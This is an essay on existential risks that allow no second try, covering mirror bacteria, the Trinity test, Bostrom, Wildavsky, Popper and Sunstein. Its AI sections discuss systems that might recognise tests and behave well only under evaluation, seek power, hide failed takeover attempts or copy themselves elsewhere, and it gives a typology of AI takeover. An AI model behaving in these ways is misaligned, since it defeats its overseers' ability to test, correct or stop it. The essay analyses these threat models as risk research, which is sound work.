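Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

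In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 co-authors argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, estimated that doing so was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

They feared that such a bacterium would have few natural enemies. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and must cut up foreign proteins to mount a full response. Either step might fail with reversed molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones. The bacteria could still find food, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live mainly on light and carbon dioxide. Adamala and her co-authors could not rule out lethal infections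 in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They thought a release would probably be irreversible because bacteria multiply, spread and evolve. New drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and field or find every cell in the soil and sea. Scientists could design the bacteria to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but an accident or a deliberate change might undo that safeguard.

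The makers of a mirror bacterium could destroy the culture, so making one would not itself be a disaster. With the first atomic bomb, the feared catastrophe would have happened during the test itself. But even if mirror bacteria were harmless in a sealed flask, that would not show how they would behave in a forest, and only releasing them would test that completely.

Scientists can learn something about the risk from safer experiments, such as exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins or measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness. If immune systems recognised mirror molecules well, or if bacteria grew too poorly on those nutrients to survive in the wild, the case for alarm would be much weaker. Adamala and her co-authors said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily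 dangerous, and asked funders not to support attempts to make them.

Other scientists have questioned how urgent the danger is and how much research to restrict. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror-image molecules. Adamala and her co-authors did not want to stop it either, but it is hard to decide which work to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Scientists discussed where to set the limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The same year, UNESCO's bioethics committee, whose advice is not binding, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life.

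### Why the physicists went ahead and the biologists proposed to stop

The physicists could point to natural events that resembled their experiments. Stars had been heating the same elements for billions of years, and cosmic rays had been colliding long before anyone built an accelerator. But as far as anyone knows, no mirror bacterium has ever existed in nature. Biologists can look at invasive species and new diseases, but these have ordinary molecules, and mirror bacteria would be dangerous because their molecules are reversed.

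The physicists also had an easier prediction to make. Konopinski and his co-authors could list the likely reactions, exaggerate them all and still find that the burning would not sustain itself. Nobody can do the same for an organism that might meet millions of other species and evolve as it spread. Adamala and her co-authors therefore said only that they could not rule out a catastrophe, whereas Bethe had said that ignition was impossible.

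Both groups relied on foresight, which shows that step 7 of Bostrom's argument does not always count against going ahead. The step requires people to assess the danger beforehand, and they may conclude that there is none.

The physicists also had more to lose by stopping. The bomb's makers were at war and at first feared that Germany would build one before them, and RHIC and the LHC were nearly ready to run by the time of the collider reviews. Nobody yet depends on mirror bacteria, and chemists can pursue most of the expected medical benefits with mirror molecules alone. The people who judged the bomb and the colliders safe mostly worked on them or in the same field, which is why Kent wanted outsiders involved. Several of the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were arguing against their own research, so they are less likely to be biased in its favour, though they could still be wrong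 about the danger.

A decision not to try has its own weakness, because people have to keep making it. A moratorium on mirror bacteria has to hold in every capable laboratory for as long as the danger remains. Bethe and his colleagues had to be right about Trinity only once, though Bethe thought any improved bomb would need a fresh calculation.

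## Whether the argument needs an adversary

The first atomic bomb, particle colliders and mirror bacteria show that people can face a risk that allows no second try even when they have no opponent. Many writers on AI fear an adversary, meaning an agent that adapts its behaviour to defeat people's precautions. They often say that humanity will get only one try at building a machine much cleverer than itself. This claim can mean that failure would be terminal, that failure is likely, or that safe trials would not reveal the fault beforehand.

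Steps 1 to 5 of the argument depend only on the failure being terminal, whether a hostile machine or an asteroid causes it. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on step 6, that people learn too little from safe trials and lesser failures. A case for alarm about a particular project needs all three claims, because the failure might be very improbable, or people might find the fault in a test and correct it.

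Suppose engineers have 1,000 designs for a machine, and half of them have a fatal fault. A safe test passes every good design and catches 99 per cent of the bad ones. Of the 505 designs that pass, 5 are bad, so an engineer who picks one of the 505 at random and builds it has about a 1 per cent risk of a fatal failure. If the test catches only half of the bad designs, 250 of the 750 that pass are bad, and the risk is one in three. The failure is just as fatal in both cases, and half of the original designs are bad in both.

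### Carlsmith on critical tries

Writers on AI risk use the phrase "first critical try" for the first time an AI system's failure could be terminal. In a 2024 essay, Joe Carlsmith asked what the phrase means and whether it applies only to AI. He says that, in a sense, anyone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith also imagines scientists doing a small experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment were unsafe, it might set off an eruption that killed everyone, but the evidence suggests that it is safe.

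No existential risk can be managed by learning from failure, so the fact that this applies to AI cannot show that AI is more dangerous than the experiment by the volcano. The first try is not special either, because people who never want a certain failure to happen must avoid it on every later try too.

People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, such as the Moon landing, which is Carlsmith's example. They usually do it by practising where less is at stake. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came home, and Apollo 11 landed two months later. The rest of the descent was new, but Apollo 11 made it in much the same lander and under the same gravity.

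Carlsmith thinks much of the concern about AI comes from doubt that people can practise in this way. He treats this as a separate claim that needs its own support. One possible reason for the doubt is that AI systems might work against attempts to study their motives.

Carlsmith adds that a frightening attempt may not require any skill. If the evidence were less clear and the scientists put the chance of an eruption at 10 per cent, they would be reckless to go ahead, but every way of doing the experiment might still be safe. The physicists at Trinity were in this position, since nothing they did to the bomb made the air less likely to burn. He thinks AI could be similar in some respects. A machine might have no tendency to deceive its makers, even if they did not know how to remove one.

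### Two lost spacecraft and a line of forts

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) uses "you only get one try" to mean that people will not learn enough beforehand. He complains that those who hear the phrase take it to mean that nobody can learn anything beforehand, and he suggests "irretrievability" as a name that might be harder to misread. Only one of his three examples involves an enemy.

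NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so that they could correct faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent a change meant to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Yudkowsky argues that the radio link never made a machine on Mars as easy to fix as a car on Earth, because it helped only with faults that left the link working.

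NASA lost contact with the second spacecraft, Mars Observer, in August 1993, eleven months after launch and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had vacuum chambers, experience of earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it had no way to test the valve on Earth in eleven months of weightlessness.

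Mars Observer is good evidence that careful people can miss a fault in safe trials. Viking 1 is weaker evidence because, as one reader commented, the mistake was in software written on Earth, where more diligence could have caught it. Another reader pointed out that the engineers were short of time, since a completely flat battery would have disabled the lander anyway. Viking 1 is a better example of how a failure can destroy the means of repair.

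Both spacecraft were lost for good, but NASA could try again, and in 1996 it launched spare copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that the scientists who had staked their careers on Mars Observer had one try, but that humanity as a whole could obviously try again.

His third example is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to prevent Germany from winning a war by sudden attack. The forts left a gap at the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills. French commanders expected an invading army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army, protected by aircraft, crossed it faster than that, and France surrendered in June.

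Readers who cited military historians corrected part of this story. The forts were meant to divert a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and they did. The French lost because other German forces came through the Ardennes and surrounded the armies in the north. Some French war games, a form of safe trial, had suggested that this could happen, but the high command discounted them.

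The fall of France was also not terminal in Bostrom's sense, because other countries kept fighting and Allied armies freed France in 1944. Humanity has no such allies. Germany also had only one try at the attack through the Ardennes, and it succeeded. As one commenter pointed out, both sides in a war have to get it right the first time, and one of them often does. Having only one try therefore does not make failure likely.

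### What an adversary adds

The valve on Mars Observer did not leak because NASA had overlooked it. The German army went through the Ardennes partly because the French had defended it lightly. Suppose that forts cover 95 per cent of a border. An attacker who picks a spot at random gets through one time in twenty, but an attacker who knows where the gap is gets through every time. If the defenders extend the forts to 99 per cent of the border, the random attacker's chance falls to one in a hundred, and the other attacker's chance does not change at all. (Evolution can have a similar effect without any intelligence, because bacteria that happen on a gap multiply.)

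An adversary can also behave differently when someone is testing it. Yudkowsky says that lending someone ten dollars cannot show whether to trust them with a billion, since a patient thief would pay back the ten. In the comments, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that rockets and cars do not try to work out whether they are in a test, so engineers can learn a great deal by launching a dummy with the same mass as an astronaut. But an AI system that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

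People have built cars that do something like this. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The adversary was the group of people at Volkswagen who arranged the deception, not the car. Regulators missed it for years in laboratory tests, and researchers discovered it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. They could do so because humanity could survive the extra pollution. If the hidden behaviour caused extinction, observing it in ordinary use would mean suffering the disaster.

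In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 designs had a fatal fault. If every bad design can recognise the test and pass it, all 1,000 pass and the risk stays at one half. Repeating the test does not help either, because the bad designs pass every round. Repetition does help with ordinary faults. A test that misses half of them in each round will miss only about one in a thousand over ten rounds, provided that the rounds are independent.

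This assumes that the machine recognises a test every time and that people have no other way of examining it. Kokotajlo thinks that very realistic tests, together with ways to stop an AI system from noticing them, could make a first try more like a second. One commenter puts much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, because it might expose a dangerous plan before the system could carry it out. Another replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. The French war games had the same weakness, in that people had a warning and still went ahead.

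Finally, an adversary can block repairs. Viking 1 lost its radio link by accident, but an adversary would cut such a link on purpose. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread, with an AI system that plans well. Such a system would have a reason to gain and keep power whatever its objectives were, because power would help it achieve them. If those objectives conflicted with what people wanted, it would try to defeat their attempts to stop it.

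Unlike a natural hazard, an adversary can lose, and people may be able to deter it. A machine that tried to take over might itself have only one try, and if people caught it, they could study a failure that fell short of extinction. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about how reassuring this was. Some thought that a machine might hide its failed attempts or copy itself somewhere safe before making them. An attempt could also kill everyone even if the machine gained nothing by it. Another commenter feared that a few clumsy failures would persuade people that the danger was small, while later machines learned from them what to avoid.

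### Tries and deadlines

A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether any extinction threat gives people more than one try. His examples were a giant asteroid about to hit the Earth, global warming that went on until farming was impossible, and genetically engineered humans who turned out to be psychopaths and killed everyone else. Extinction is irreversible in all of them. He argued that if "one try" meant only that, it would add nothing to the word "extinction".

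The most helpful reply distinguished a critical try from a deadline. A try is critical if making it is likely to prevent any further tries. An approaching asteroid sets a deadline. People might have time for several missions to deflect it, one, or none, depending on how early they saw it and how fast they could work. If a mission missed, the asteroid would stay on the same course, and the next one could use what people had learned. The commenter thought global warming was also more like a deadline. Launching a superintelligence would be a critical try, and so would creating the engineered humans, because they could stop their makers from ever trying again.

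A critical try does not require an opponent. If people built a shield close to the Earth to stop an asteroid, they could not find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived, when it would be too late to build another. A different commenter suggested that a deflection mission might break the asteroid into more pieces than anyone could deflect.

People who face a deadline should start early and work fast. If nothing forces them to make a critical try, they have more reason to wait, as long as they can learn something by waiting.

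It also affects whether several projects are better than one. Suppose five countries each send a mission with an even chance of deflecting the asteroid. If the missions are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and one success is enough. (The chance is lower if they share a fault, for instance because the same company built all the rockets.) Five laboratories racing to build a superintelligence do not provide this safety. One commenter thought the fastest project would determine the outcome, in which case five projects with an even chance each are no better than one. If a failure in any of the five could end humanity, all five would have to succeed, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent.

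The reader had also asked what counts as a first try. If deflecting a small asteroid counted as practice for a large one, he said, then people might as well call GPT-2, a language model from 2019, their first try at surviving AI. Several replies treated this as a matter of degree that depends on how closely the new try resembles earlier ones. Kokotajlo gave the example of sending astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip, which is hardly a new try. This is again the question of transfer, which arises with or without an opponent. As another commenter remarked, someone who fears that a bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one a tenth as powerful.

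### Whether an AI failure is terminal without an adversary

In the argument so far, the adversary makes failure more likely and harder to detect. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that, for AI, the adversary is also what makes failure terminal. On this view, people have only one try if a failed attempt to give an AI system the right aims produces a schemer that wants to seize power, but the failure is not existential if the system instead cheats at its tasks or blunders in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) finds that AI systems with the wrong goals need not threaten humanity's existence, but that the result could be existential if they seek power and succeed.

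This is a strong objection to treating every AI failure as one that could cause extinction. Carlsmith describes the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown as passive, and most software faults are passive too. A system that merely works badly leaves survivors, who can switch it off, find out what went wrong and build a better one. On this view, trial and error is enough to fix such faults, and only power-seeking systems require another approach.

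But the harm a fault does also depends on what the system controls. An AI system that reported a nuclear attack by mistake, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, could help to start a war without wanting anything. A program might also be impossible to remove even if it isn't intelligent enough to resist. One commenter imagined a computer virus, built on a language model, that ran on so many machines that removing it would require searching every large computer on the planet. The spread of such a virus would be irreversible, though not necessarily terminal.

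The danger also does not have to come from a single powerful machine. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith discusses what he calls a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He distinguishes four versions:

| Version | How humans would lose control | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent takes over by itself | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any one agent |
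| Coordination | Several agents agree to take over together | Stopping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately at about the same time | Little, once humans depend on such agents |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

In the last two versions the agents need no common plan, and might even be fighting each other. Something like a war could give many of them the same opportunity at once. Trial and error works better when more time passes between one agent's attempt and the next. If one system escapes its makers' control and another does so six months later, people have six months to deal with the first and learn from it. But each of these agents still seeks power, so all four versions involve adversaries of some kind.

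Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to permanent loss that requires no hostile machine. They argue that as AI systems take over human work and thinking, people will lose influence over the economy, the state and other large institutions. People have this influence partly through deliberate control and partly because institutions have needed their participation, which has helped keep those institutions in line with what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think both sources of influence could weaken until the loss amounted to an existential catastrophe, even without any single great advance in AI.

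*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this sort of loss as unintentional, with no single agent or event causing it. In the pathway it maps, people lose paid work to AI systems until they cannot afford what they need to survive. It also describes how a series of lesser disruptions could wear down a society's resilience until another event caused a catastrophe. People can learn from each disruption, but it may also leave them less able to apply what they learned.

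If the loss in these scenarios would be permanent, they show that an AI failure could be terminal without an adversary. But a society losing its influence this way still has people in it, and at first they have money, votes and the ability to switch things off. They could use trial and error, noticing that a change had gone badly and reversing it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still avoid the danger, but only with a great deal of research, regulation and international cooperation.

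*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the drift they predict as "effectively irreversible". It also identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If people saw the harm and interrupted that progress, the early losses would be lesser failures and the final loss might never happen.

People might also see the harm and carry on. A company that kept its staff could lose business to a rival that replaced its own, and a country might fear falling behind other countries. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay therefore counted a process as critical if people are unlikely to stop it once it has begun, whether because they are unable or unwilling. Unwillingness alone does not make a loss irreversible. But if people delay until they no longer have the money, votes or skills to reverse it, the loss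 becomes irreversible, even if no machine has tried to take power from them.

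## The case for trial and error, and the cost of relying on foresight

Bostrom concluded that people must prevent existential disasters by foresight because they cannot learn by suffering one. Defenders of trial and error argue that people who try to prevent every imaginable harm are often wrong about what will happen, and that they give up knowledge and wealth that would have made them safer. Most of these writers were writing about social reforms, chemicals or power stations, so their arguments may not hold when the error could be extinction.

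### Popper on mistakes small enough to correct

The philosopher Karl Popper defended trial and error in politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He criticised "utopian engineers", who plan an ideal society and try to rebuild everything to match. He preferred "piecemeal engineers", who pick an urgent evil such as unemployment, change one institution to reduce it, and compare the result with what they expected.

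If a new unemployment insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and people can amend the scheme. They can also tell what went wrong, whereas nobody can work out which change had which effect when a government changes everything at once. Popper added that rulers committed to a grand plan have to silence people who complain about it, and so stop hearing about their mistakes.

Popper recommended trial and error provided mistakes stay small enough to correct. His argument therefore does not support experiments whose failure would be permanent, and a follower of his could accept Bostrom's conclusion about them. But the same follower would distrust any plan to prevent disaster by reorganising the whole world, since that would be utopian engineering too.

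### Wildavsky on trial without error

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days later, that the accident did not justify forbidding new technologies until someone could guarantee that nothing would go wrong. He had recently published an article in the magazine against the pursuit of zero risk. In the letter, he pointed out that people who must know how an action will turn out before they take it can never do anything new. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

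Wildavsky thought that people become safer over time by making mistakes and correcting them. First models are rarely reliable, and the fewer trials people make, the more faults remain uncorrected. Proving safety beforehand is also extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical harm after another.

Wildavsky expanded the argument into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988). It contrasts anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, or recovering from dangers that nobody predicted. People need spare resources to recover, so he thought that expensive precautions could make them less safe. Walter Olson's review in *Reason*, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, cites an estimate by Peter Huber, an expert on liability law, that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.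 The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of income, since healthy people also find it easier to earn more. Olson concludes that a rule costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves probably causes more deaths than it prevents.

Precautions can also create new dangers. If regulators block nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. Nichols and Wildavsky pointed out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device added to a reactor interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that make an accident more likely.

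In his book, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thinks resilience is usually better. In the letter, he was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leave the rest until they occurred. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already accepted that if the slightest error could spread through a society and cause a catastrophe, its members would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". But they noted that people can imagine any number of nightmares and might use up their resources preventing disasters that would never have happened.

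Extinction is the clearest case of a difficulty nobody could recover from, so Wildavsky had already conceded much of what Bostrom's argument needs. They still disagree about how to handle poorly understood dangers. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky reserves anticipation mainly for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent, and recommends resilience for the rest. But few unprecedented disasters are easy to predict, and resilience is useless against one that kills everyone.

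The letter has a similar gap. Wildavsky says that the more we trust future generations to choose wisely, the less we need to anticipate problems on their behalf. That is sensible for most of the problems we might leave them, but it assumes that they will exist.

### Deutsch and Fuller on knowledge and recovery

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people die in disasters because they do not know how to prevent them. Many cholera victims must have died near fires on which they could have boiled their water, had they known to. He thinks whole societies have also perished because they lacked knowledge. People who avoid everything not known to be safe are assuming that their present way of life is safe, and Deutsch thinks history gives them no reason to believe that.

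This is a good argument against stopping research in general, since a civilisation without rockets could not deflect an asteroid. But Deutsch says that the harm an innovation can do is always limited, provided that it does not destroy the growth of knowledge. Extinction would end that growth, so his exception covers the dangers that worry Bostrom most. People may also learn how to cause a disaster before they learn how to prevent it. They learned to build hydrogen bombs long before they could reliably shoot down a missile carrying one, and they still cannot stop a large attack.

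In an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller criticises Bostrom's outlook as "precautionary rather than proactionary", meaning that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and overlooks the opportunities that upheaval can bring. Fuller thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. In another essay for IEET, he writes that humans are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate everyone, and that they could recover from their mistakes.

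Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, who asked how people would rebuild after a war that had killed perhaps a quarter or half of the population. Fuller suggests that the survivors might advance faster than their ancestors did, much as countries that industrialised late learned from those that went first. He also thinks that preparing for recovery is useful even if the disaster never happens, and cites the internet as a technology developed in case of nuclear attack. This example is only partly right, because the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, was built mainly to let researchers share computers. An engineer at RAND had, however, designed a similar network to survive an attack.

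If Fuller is right about human powers, the irreversibility argument is sound but applies to nothing that people are likely to do. He offers little evidence that he is right about them. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so nobody found out whether Kahn's plans for recovery would have worked. Kahn's advice is more useful for a disaster that leaves some people alive, because stores of food, tools and records might let them rebuild a civilisation that would otherwise have been permanently lost.

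Fuller also complains that Bostrom refuses to consider that human minds might one day exist outside human bodies. But Bostrom had written in 2013 that this might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

### What Bostrom would put in place of trial and error

Bostrom's 2002 proposals went well beyond the readiness to use force described earlier. He wanted shared international funding for reducing existential risks, more money for tracking asteroids, and a public watchdog that could order reviews of hazardous physics experiments. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a profitable technology, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, researchers might develop vaccines and sensors before anyone could engineer a worse virus.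 He also wanted to promote surveillance technology, because it would make rules easier to enforce.

Bostrom did not want to stop technological development. Stopping it permanently would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, because a civilisation that never develops advanced technology has lost most of its potential. In 2013 he compared humanity to a rocket in midair, which could burn less fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out.

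By then Bostrom was also more worried about his own remedy. He wrote that people would have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time" and that few institutions could do this consistently. Less capable ones might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and could increase existential risk overall. In a note he suggested that people who become more afraid of existential risks should become less afraid of smaller ones, such as occasional terrorist attacks, so that total fear stays about the same.

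Bostrom made his most drastic proposals six years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would want to use it, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. His hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce something like this, which would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless there were far stronger policing within countries or government above them. He did not claim that this was true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

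To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers would examine the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could watch the entire world for less than 1 per cent of its economic output. He also considered locking people up in advance if they seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, a threshold at which up to 99 of every 100 prisoners might be innocent.

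Bostrom himself warned that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to express unpopular opinions. He also warned that a world government captured by a bad ideology "might never allow experiments with alternatives", so nobody could discover a better way. This is very close to Popper's fear about utopian planners. Bostrom gave no overall verdict on whether to build either system, and said only that the hypothesis was an extra reason to do so.

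The surveillance proposal does not depend entirely on irreversibility. Bostrom counted civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of people died, or if world output fell by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could survive that and learn from it. In his example, the loss of a few cities persuades people to accept extreme measures, but he worries that they would learn too slowly. A blogger could publish instructions for a weapon in an afternoon, while a system to stop people from using it would take many years to build.

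### Whether foresight can do the job

Foresight requires accurate predictions, but people have few chances to test their predictions about unprecedented disasters. As Wildavsky put it, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Even for a repeatable accident, experience corrects estimates slowly. *Science and Its Limits* considers an official upper estimate that a reactor core would melt once in 2,000 years of operation. After 1,500 reactor-years without a melted core, one could be only about 50 per cent confident that the estimate was not too optimistic. Those years accumulated fairly quickly because many reactors were running at once. We have only one Earth, so gathering as much evidence about a yearly risk of extinction would take 1,500 years.

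Successful prevention is hard to recognise too. If a government bans a technology and no disaster follows, the ban may have saved everyone or the technology may have been harmless. Bostrom would allow an attack on a country developing a weapon that could destroy the biosphere, but the attackers could not point afterwards to the disaster they had prevented, and if they had been wrong about the danger, they might never find out. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, warns that people acting for a supposed greater good have often destroyed life on a massive scale, and could bring about an existential catastrophe while trying to prevent one.

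Preventive measures may also be impossible to undo. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself this century, and universal surveillance would reduce that to 1 per cent. If surveillance also carried a 5 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, the total risk of an existential disaster would fall to about 6 per cent. If the chance of tyranny were 15 per cent, the total would rise to about 16 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and nobody could safely learn the chance of permanent tyranny by setting up the system and waiting. The irreversibility argument therefore applies to surveillance as much as to the dangers it is meant to prevent.

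Bostrom suggests that governments might build the system in advance and keep most of it switched off until they needed it. This would shorten the delay in an emergency. He admits that it could also make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle.

Surveillance would also have to work extraordinarily well. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 per cent, eight would succeed. If each success destroyed a city, the harm would be terrible, but the police could study how those eight had got through. If a single success could kill everyone, the police would have to stop all 8,000. For a 90 per cent chance of doing that, they could miss no more than about one attempt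 in 76,000, assuming the attempts were independent. They could still learn by trial and error from foiled plots and ordinary crimes, but never from a plot that had succeeded.

Critics have also questioned whether the world is as vulnerable as Bostrom fears. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But Bostrom is considering weapons so powerful that a handful of people would be enough. He estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and stresses the drawbacks of relying too heavily on government.

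### Sunstein's narrower precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to reserve precaution for the cases that most need it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a general rule against taking risks defeats itself because every option carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others untreated. A rule against any option that might do harm would therefore forbid every option, including inaction.

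Sunstein defended two narrower rules, which he developed further in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). The first is that people should be willing to pay something to keep their options open when a loss would be irreversible, which is the economists' idea of option value. The second is that they may take special precautions when the worst outcome would be catastrophic, even if nobody can give a reliable probability for it. In both cases, he wants them to consider the costs of the precautions and the risks they create.

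These limits answer Wildavsky's point about the steam engine. An exploding boiler kills people nearby, and engineers elsewhere can learn why it burst, so neither rule would have kept steam engines off the market until someone had proved them safe. The limits are less help in deciding how much surveillance to accept, since either too much or too little could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Sunstein saw this difficulty and wanted people to compare the risks, but that requires some idea of the probabilities, which people lack when a danger is new.

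"Irreversible" also needs a stricter meaning than in ordinary speech. Sunstein points out that, in one sense, every death is irreversible, and so is spending money on a power station that turns out to be unnecessary. If any permanent loss triggered the rule, it would apply to nearly every decision and become the general precaution that he rejects.

### Burton on learning how to learn

Repeated mistakes can teach people more than how to solve one problem. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the term "deutero-learning" for learning how to learn. Someone who has repaired many different engines will probably find the fault in an unfamiliar one faster than a beginner would, because he has picked up habits that work for engines in general. Bateson thought that all living things form such habits, since errors are harmful and good habits reduce their number.

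Burton extends Bostrom's point by arguing that people cannot develop habits for dealing with existential disasters, because they cannot go through a series of them. They need the skill that normally comes from practice without having practiced, which Burton calls "a problem of third-order learning".

Habits formed on other problems can help people with a new one. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air exaggerated every danger they were unsure about, as careful engineers often do, and they reached the right answer. But a habit that works well for one kind of problem can mislead people about another. Bateson thought that habits save effort partly because people stop examining them, so Burton recommends being wary even of the habits of abstract reasoning that foresight depends on.

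Burton also objects to sorting disasters into endurable and terminal ones before they happen. Bostrom's example of an endurable global disaster was the thinning of the ozone layer, but Burton replies that we can call it endurable only because people acted in time. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. The models that followed predicted a gradual loss, and none predicted the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to limit the gases, and tightened the limits as they learned more.

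Scientists had predicted which gases would threaten the ozone layer, but they learned from the ozone hole that their predictions had been too mild. They could act on what they learned because the damage was still partial and the layer could recover. If the first visible sign had been the loss of the whole layer, they would have had only their predictions to guide them in preventing it.

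## How and why writers on AI risk took up the argument

When Bostrom ruled out trial and error in 2002, artificial intelligence was one of many dangers he listed, and he wanted people to develop it sooner rather than later. By 2025, other writers were using the same argument to call for a worldwide halt. In the early texts, failure is final because it kills everyone, and several later ones add that a machine would stop people from correcting it.

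### One danger among many

Bostrom gave "badly programmed superintelligence" a single paragraph. He wrote that when people create the first machine much cleverer than themselves, they might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe them out. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly from most to least likely, and put this one fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off.

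The paragraph does not mention trial and error, which Bostrom had already ruled out for every existential risk. The machine it describes is hardly an adversary, since it kills people as a side effect of its work and never has to deceive its makers or get round their precautions. In a note, Bostrom called it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war. At this stage the case for treating AI differently from other technologies depended only on irreversibility.

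He accepted the argument but still recommended developing superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them with other dangers. It might, for example, shorten the period between the first destructive nanotechnology and the first defences against it. This is consistent with his rejection of trial and error, which implies that people need foresight but not that they should wait.

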